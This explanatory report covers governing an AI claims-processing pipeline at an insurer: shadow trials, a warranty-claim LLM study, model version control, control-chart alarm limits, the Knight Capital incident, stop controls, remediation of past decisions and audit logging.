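The people who build the pipeline should not see the test files or their answers. Hatzesberger and Nonneman applied this rule to AI agents that translated two actuarial reserving programs from one programming language to another. They wrote the tests in advance, 14 for the first program and 15 for the second, and kept the expected values where the translating agent could not read them. The agents passed every test in all ten runs of each program, in one case after four rounds of corrections. The researchers warn that a translation can pass every test and still contain errors in code that the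 tests do not reach.

### Running beside the adjusters

The insurer can run the pipeline for four weeks on all new claims, about 7,600, while adjusters continue to make the decisions. This tests the pipeline on the current month's forms and at Monday morning volume, which a test set of old claims cannot do. The software records what the pipeline would have paid or refused but sends nothing. The trial still processes medical records, so data protection law applies to it.

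If the pipeline and the adjusters disagree on 6% of the claims, a third person can read those 456 files without knowing which answer came from the pipeline. This takes about 114 hours and also shows how often the adjusters are wrong. The third person should read some of the claims on which they agreed too, because both can make the same mistake.

The insurer can then let the pipeline decide 5% of claims, about 95 a week. It should choose them at random, since a trial on the easiest claims would give little information about the rest. Adjusters can check all 95 in about 24 hours of work. A fault that makes 10% of decisions wrong would cost about $19,000 a week, compared with $385,000 if the pipeline handled every claim. The insurer might then move to 25% and later to all claims, with a written condition for each step, such as no more than one serious error in the previous 400 claims. Even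 a clean trial provides little evidence about rare common-cause faults, so the insurer still needs monitoring and a way to stop the pipeline.

### A study of claim automation

*Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (Mo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested a model meant for a setting with strict governance. The researchers used about 2 million vehicle warranty claims, in which technicians had described the customer's complaint, the cause and the repair. The model read the complaint and cause and proposed the repair, to help an adjuster decide faster. It did not set an amount or pay anything. They ran a small open model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, on their own computers and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on past claims.

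They measured whether each output had the required format, whether it contained a usable answer, and whether people judged that answer to match the recorded repair. An answer with only minor omissions scored 0.8 out of 1 and counted as accurate. The last column of the table combines the second and third measures.

| Model | Correct format | Usable answer | Accurate, among usable answers | Accurate, among all 200 claims |
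|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 8% | 56.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with format instructions | 6.5% | 29.5% | 64.4% | 19% |
| Qwen-Instruct with format instructions | 86.5% | 97.5% | 62.1% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, fine-tuned | 100% | 100% | 81.5% | 81.5% |

An insurer that looked only at accuracy among usable answers would rate the first three models about equally. The fine-tuned model was clearly the best. Its accuracy rose to 92.0% on claims with clear, consistent records, but a live pipeline also receives unclear claims. The 81.5% was measured on 200 cases, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 86%. That is good enough to help an adjuster, but the error rate is still far above the 0.5% in the injury insurer's example.

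Mo and colleagues also compared the overall pattern of answers with past practice. Repair shops normally replace a tyre with a damaged sidewall because a patch is unsafe. Of 2,953 such claims in the data, only four ended in a repair. The fine-tuned model proposed one repair, Qwen-Instruct proposed 65 and DeepSeek-R1 with format instructions proposed 262. An adjuster might find a single proposal to patch a tyre reasonable, but the total of 262 is obviously wrong. An insurer can easily run this kind of test wherever it knows roughly how often an outcome should occur.

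Individual answers can be wrong even when the totals match. The fine-tuned model proposed one repair, so it must have missed at least three of the four actual repairs. The reference answers also come from technicians' records, so a model can score well by repeating the technicians' mistakes. The researchers found that some records contained administrative notes instead of the actual repair, and that no automatic filter removed them all.

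Their error analysis probably missed some failures. They had GPT-4o mini score 1,500 answers and then inspected the 81 that scored below 0.8. Of these, 35 were equivalent to the recorded repair or differed only in how precisely they named the part. The other 46 omitted a repair or named the wrong action or part. When people scored 200 claims, 18.5% fell below 0.8, compared with 5.4% when the model did the scoring. The two samples may differ, but the gap suggests that the model scored more leniently than people did.

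In the study, the fine-tuned model also beat five commercial models, including GPT-5.2. That comparison measured how closely the text resembled the technicians' wording, which favors a model trained on that wording. All five models are now old. The researchers had not yet deployed their system, so the results do not show how well it handles new kinds of claims or how adjusters behave once they rely on it.

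### Controlling changes

Test results apply only to the version the insurer tested. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that a new model version, a reworded instruction or an updated reference document can change a system's behaviour without any visible change to its code. The insurer should therefore record the model version, instructions and reference documents, and treat a change to any of them as a new release.

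Keeping the model version fixed can be difficult. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offered model names that included a version or date, but only five documented a version that customers could fix, and only two published a list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they received was the one described in the safety tests.

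The same model can behave differently when another company hosts it. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service lacks. Such a filter might block a graphic description of an injury, so changing hosts also requires a new test. An insurer that runs an open model on its own computers, as the warranty researchers did, controls the version completely but has to maintain the system itself.

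Faults at the supplier can affect a fixed version too. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite three faults at Anthropic in August 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Customers had changed nothing. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that monitoring only error messages and response times will not reveal such faults, and recommends running tests continuously. The injury insurer could process 200 test claims every night and the full 1,000 before each planned change. It should also change one thing at a time, because releasing a new model and new instructions together makes it hard to find the cause of a problem.

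Chishti and colleagues propose that customers write down minimum standards for each type of risk and block any update that fails one. The injury insurer might require that no payment exceeds the limit, that the system finds the second injury in all 50 test claims that have one, and that the overall error rate is no higher than before. With only a single overall score, an improvement in reading dates could hide a decline in reading treatment plans. The researchers admit they set their own thresholds by intuition. They also found that identical requests sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so the insurer should run each test claim several times.

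A useful measure for each update is the share of test claims whose outcome changes, which *RADE* (2026) calls behavioral drift. If a new version changes 12 outcomes out of 1,000, correcting eight old errors and making four new ones, drift is 1.2% and the error rate falls. Somebody should still read the four new errors, since they may all come from one type of letter. A reserve that falls from $20,000 to $19,200 does not count as drift because the claim still receives a reserve. The insurer therefore has to compare the amounts as well.

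The insurer also needs new test claims. If developers keep adjusting the instructions until the pipeline passes the same 1,000 claims, the score will improve more than the pipeline does. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a permanent set and a new one.

### Setting alarm limits

Once the pipeline is live, a few weekly figures can reveal a change that individual files do not show.

| Figure | What a change could mean |
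|---|---|
| Average reserve | A new model version, misread bills or real medical inflation |
| Refusal rate | A misread policy rule or missing documents |
| Share of claims escalated | A new form that lowers confidence scores, or a threshold that somebody changed |
| Share of outputs that reviewers override | Worse outputs, or more or less careful reviewers |

A fall in the share of cases escalated can be as serious as a rise. If the share drops from 20% to 12%, the model may have improved or become overconfident.

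A control chart helps to separate such changes from chance. For a proportion p among n claims, University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the usual alarm limits:

p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Suppose the pipeline normally refuses 10% of the 1,900 claims a week. The standard deviation is 0.69 percentage points, so limits three standard deviations from 10% are 7.9% and 12.1%. The insurer would investigate any week with more than 229 refusals or fewer than 151, compared with the usual 190. When nothing has changed, about 99.7% of results fall within three standard deviations, according to eCampusOntario, a statistics textbook. A false alarm would therefore occur about once in 370 weeks, or seven years. If the insurer watches five independent figures, it can expect a false alarm about every 17 months.

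The chart finds large changes quickly and small ones slowly:

| Refusal rate after the fault | Extra refusals a week | Chance of an alarm each week | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 19 | 7% | 15 weeks |
| 12% | 38 | 46% | 2 weeks |
| 13% | 57 | 88% | 1 week |

At 11%, the pipeline would wrongly refuse about 285 people before the alarm. Limits at two standard deviations would shorten the wait to three or four weeks but produce a false alarm about every five months. The insurer could use both sets of limits, reading 30 extra files when a figure crosses the inner limit and halting automatic refusals when it crosses the outer one. Other alarm rules are based on patterns, such as many weeks in a row above the average. These help detect small shifts, but NCSS's *P Charts* warns that using several of them makes false alarms much more frequent.

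The formula assumes that claims are independent and that the true rate stays constant, but icy weather brings more falls, and one large accident can produce 50 similar claims. If the refusal rate in past weeks varied by 1.2 points instead of 0.69, the limits should be 6.4% and 13.6%. The insurer also has to calculate the limits from weeks in which people checked a sample of decisions, or it might treat a faulty pipeline's refusal rate as normal.

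The average reserve is much harder to monitor this way. If reserves average $20,000 with a standard deviation of $40,000, the weekly average varies by about $920 through chance. A model that sets every reserve 4% too low reduces the average by $800, which is well inside the limits. The nightly test would reveal the shift because it uses the same claims every time. If the model's answer on one claim typically varies by 5% between runs, the average difference over 200 claims varies by about 0.35%, so a 4% shift would be obvious.

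### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after releasing faulty trading software and failing to stop it in time. The software did not use a language model. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. From 27 July, it copied new code to its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that signalled to this code that an order was complete, and had not tested the code again. The new release also reused the switch that had once turned on the old code.

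On 1 August, the exchange's programme began. Seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

The staged release did not help, probably because the programme that activated the new code had not started, so the earlier days did not test the code on the relevant orders. An insurer can make the same mistake by releasing a new payment rule in a quiet week when no claims meet its conditions. Knight also did not require a second technician to check the release. The SEC found that a simple double-check could have prevented the loss.

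Knight also had several warnings. Its systems sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block new orders. Senior staff saw the position grow on a screen that did not display the limits or raise an alarm.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. They then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

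### Stopping the pipeline

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that use automated trading to have a stop control, called "kill functionality", that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. The regulation does not apply to claims payments, but it is a good model for them.

An insurer can cancel a payment only before it is sent. If the pipeline waits one working day between deciding and paying, staff who discover a fault can cancel about $960,000 of payments. Most claimants will hardly notice the delay. The pipeline should delay refusal letters as well.

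Automatic limits can stop the pipeline before anybody notices a fault. The injury pipeline normally pays $4.8m in a 40-hour week, or $120,000 an hour. With a limit of $240,000 an hour, a program that paid the same $5,000 invoice repeatedly would stop after at most 48 payments. The payment system has to enforce both this limit and the $5,000 limit per claim, so that a fault in the pipeline cannot bypass them. The insurer also needs an hourly limit on the number of refusals.

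These limits mainly protect against a sudden failure like Knight's. The fault in the earlier example adds less than $10,000 an hour and would never reach the limit. Catching it depends on random reviews and alarm limits, and a person then has to stop the pipeline. The stop must therefore cover authorized payments too, which Connecticut's proposal might not require.

Any adjuster or claims supervisor on duty should be able to halt the pipeline without asking permission. Restarting it should require two people, one of them from outside the team that runs it. An unnecessary halt delays claims by a day, but waiting for a manager's approval when a halt is needed could do far more harm. The insurer should practise a halt at least once a year, outside busy periods, to check that the control works and that staff know where it is.

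Adjusters must then review the waiting claims themselves. About 380 claims arrive each working day, enough to occupy sixteen adjusters reviewing 24 each. If the insurer has kept only four adjusters, the backlog will grow by about 280 claims a day. Staff should first handle claims from people who are waiting for treatment or have lost wages, and can make part payments where the injury is clear but the final amount is not. Returning to the previous version of the pipeline may be quicker, but only if the supplier still offers it and the insurer has tested it with the current software. Skipping that test is dangerous, as Knight's attempt to return to an earlier version showed.

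### Finding and correcting past decisions

Stopping the pipeline does nothing for people who have already received a wrong decision. Suppose the insurer discovers on 24 March that the model has misread physiotherapy tables since an update on 3 March. It can correct the past decisions in this order:

1. Find the starting date by comparing the nightly test results, since the fault may be older than the update that staff suspect.
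2. List every claim that the pipeline processed after that date, about 5,700 in three weeks.
3. Run the corrected pipeline on all of them and send each claim with a different result to an adjuster.
4. Have adjusters read a random sample of the claims whose results did not change, in case the correction was incomplete.
5. Pay what the insurer owes, with interest, without waiting for claimants to ask.
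6. Correct the reserves and tell the actuary, as well as anyone else who used the figures.

The insurer also has to decide what to do about overpayments. Some will not be worth recovering, and a demand for repayment could itself be wrong if it relies on the same faulty data.

After the repair, the insurer should check whether the same failure could happen elsewhere. Knight had lost nearly $7.5m in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. The SEC found that Knight fixed that system without considering whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

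### What the log must hold

Correcting past decisions depends on the log, as does an audit years later. Hatzesberger and Nonneman recommend a log that nobody can alter, with the instructions, retrieved material, model responses and human review decisions. For each injury claim, an auditor would need:

- the original documents, with the time each one arrived
- the exact model version, its settings and the company that hosted it
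- the full instructions and any reference pages that the software supplied to the model
- the raw output of each step, before any program cleaned or shortened it
- the version of the code, the policy rules and the payment limits in force that day
- the confidence scores, the result of each automatic check and the reason for paying, refusing or escalating
- the name of any reviewer, the pages they opened, what they changed and why
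- the final payment or letter, and any later correction

If each record takes 5 megabytes, a year's log comes to about 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Privacy is a harder problem than storage, because the log contains 100,000 people's medical details. The insurer has to restrict access and set a date for deleting records it no longer needs.

Each quarter, the insurer can test the log by giving someone outside the team ten claim numbers and asking them to work out from the log how the pipeline reached each decision. If that person has to ask the developers which instructions were in use, the log is incomplete.

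### What a small firm can leave out

An insurer with 2,000 injury claims a year receives about 38 a week. An adjuster can examine all of them in less than ten hours, for about $580. A firm of this size may therefore do best to use the model as an assistant and keep a person in the loop for every decision, which also removes most of the legal difficulty.

If it still wants to automate, it can leave out the weekly control charts. With 38 claims and a normal refusal rate of 10%, the upper alarm limit would be almost 25%, so the refusal rate could double without triggering an alarm. It can also do without a validation department, a series of release stages and a full-time monitoring team. A colleague who did not build the pipeline can label 100 closed claims and check the results, although a perfect score on 100 claims shows only that the error rate is probably below 3%.

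Firms of any size need certain other controls. For a pipeline that extracts facts from claim descriptions, Hatzesberger and Nonneman list minimum controls that include acceptance criteria, human spot checks, a fixed model version, stored raw outputs and protection of personal data. A small firm that pays claims automatically also has to rerun its test claims after every change, set payment limits at the bank or in the payment system, and name a person who can stop the pipeline, with a deputy for holidays. It may have only one or two people who understand the system, so it should put the steps for stopping the pipeline on a single page that any employee can follow.
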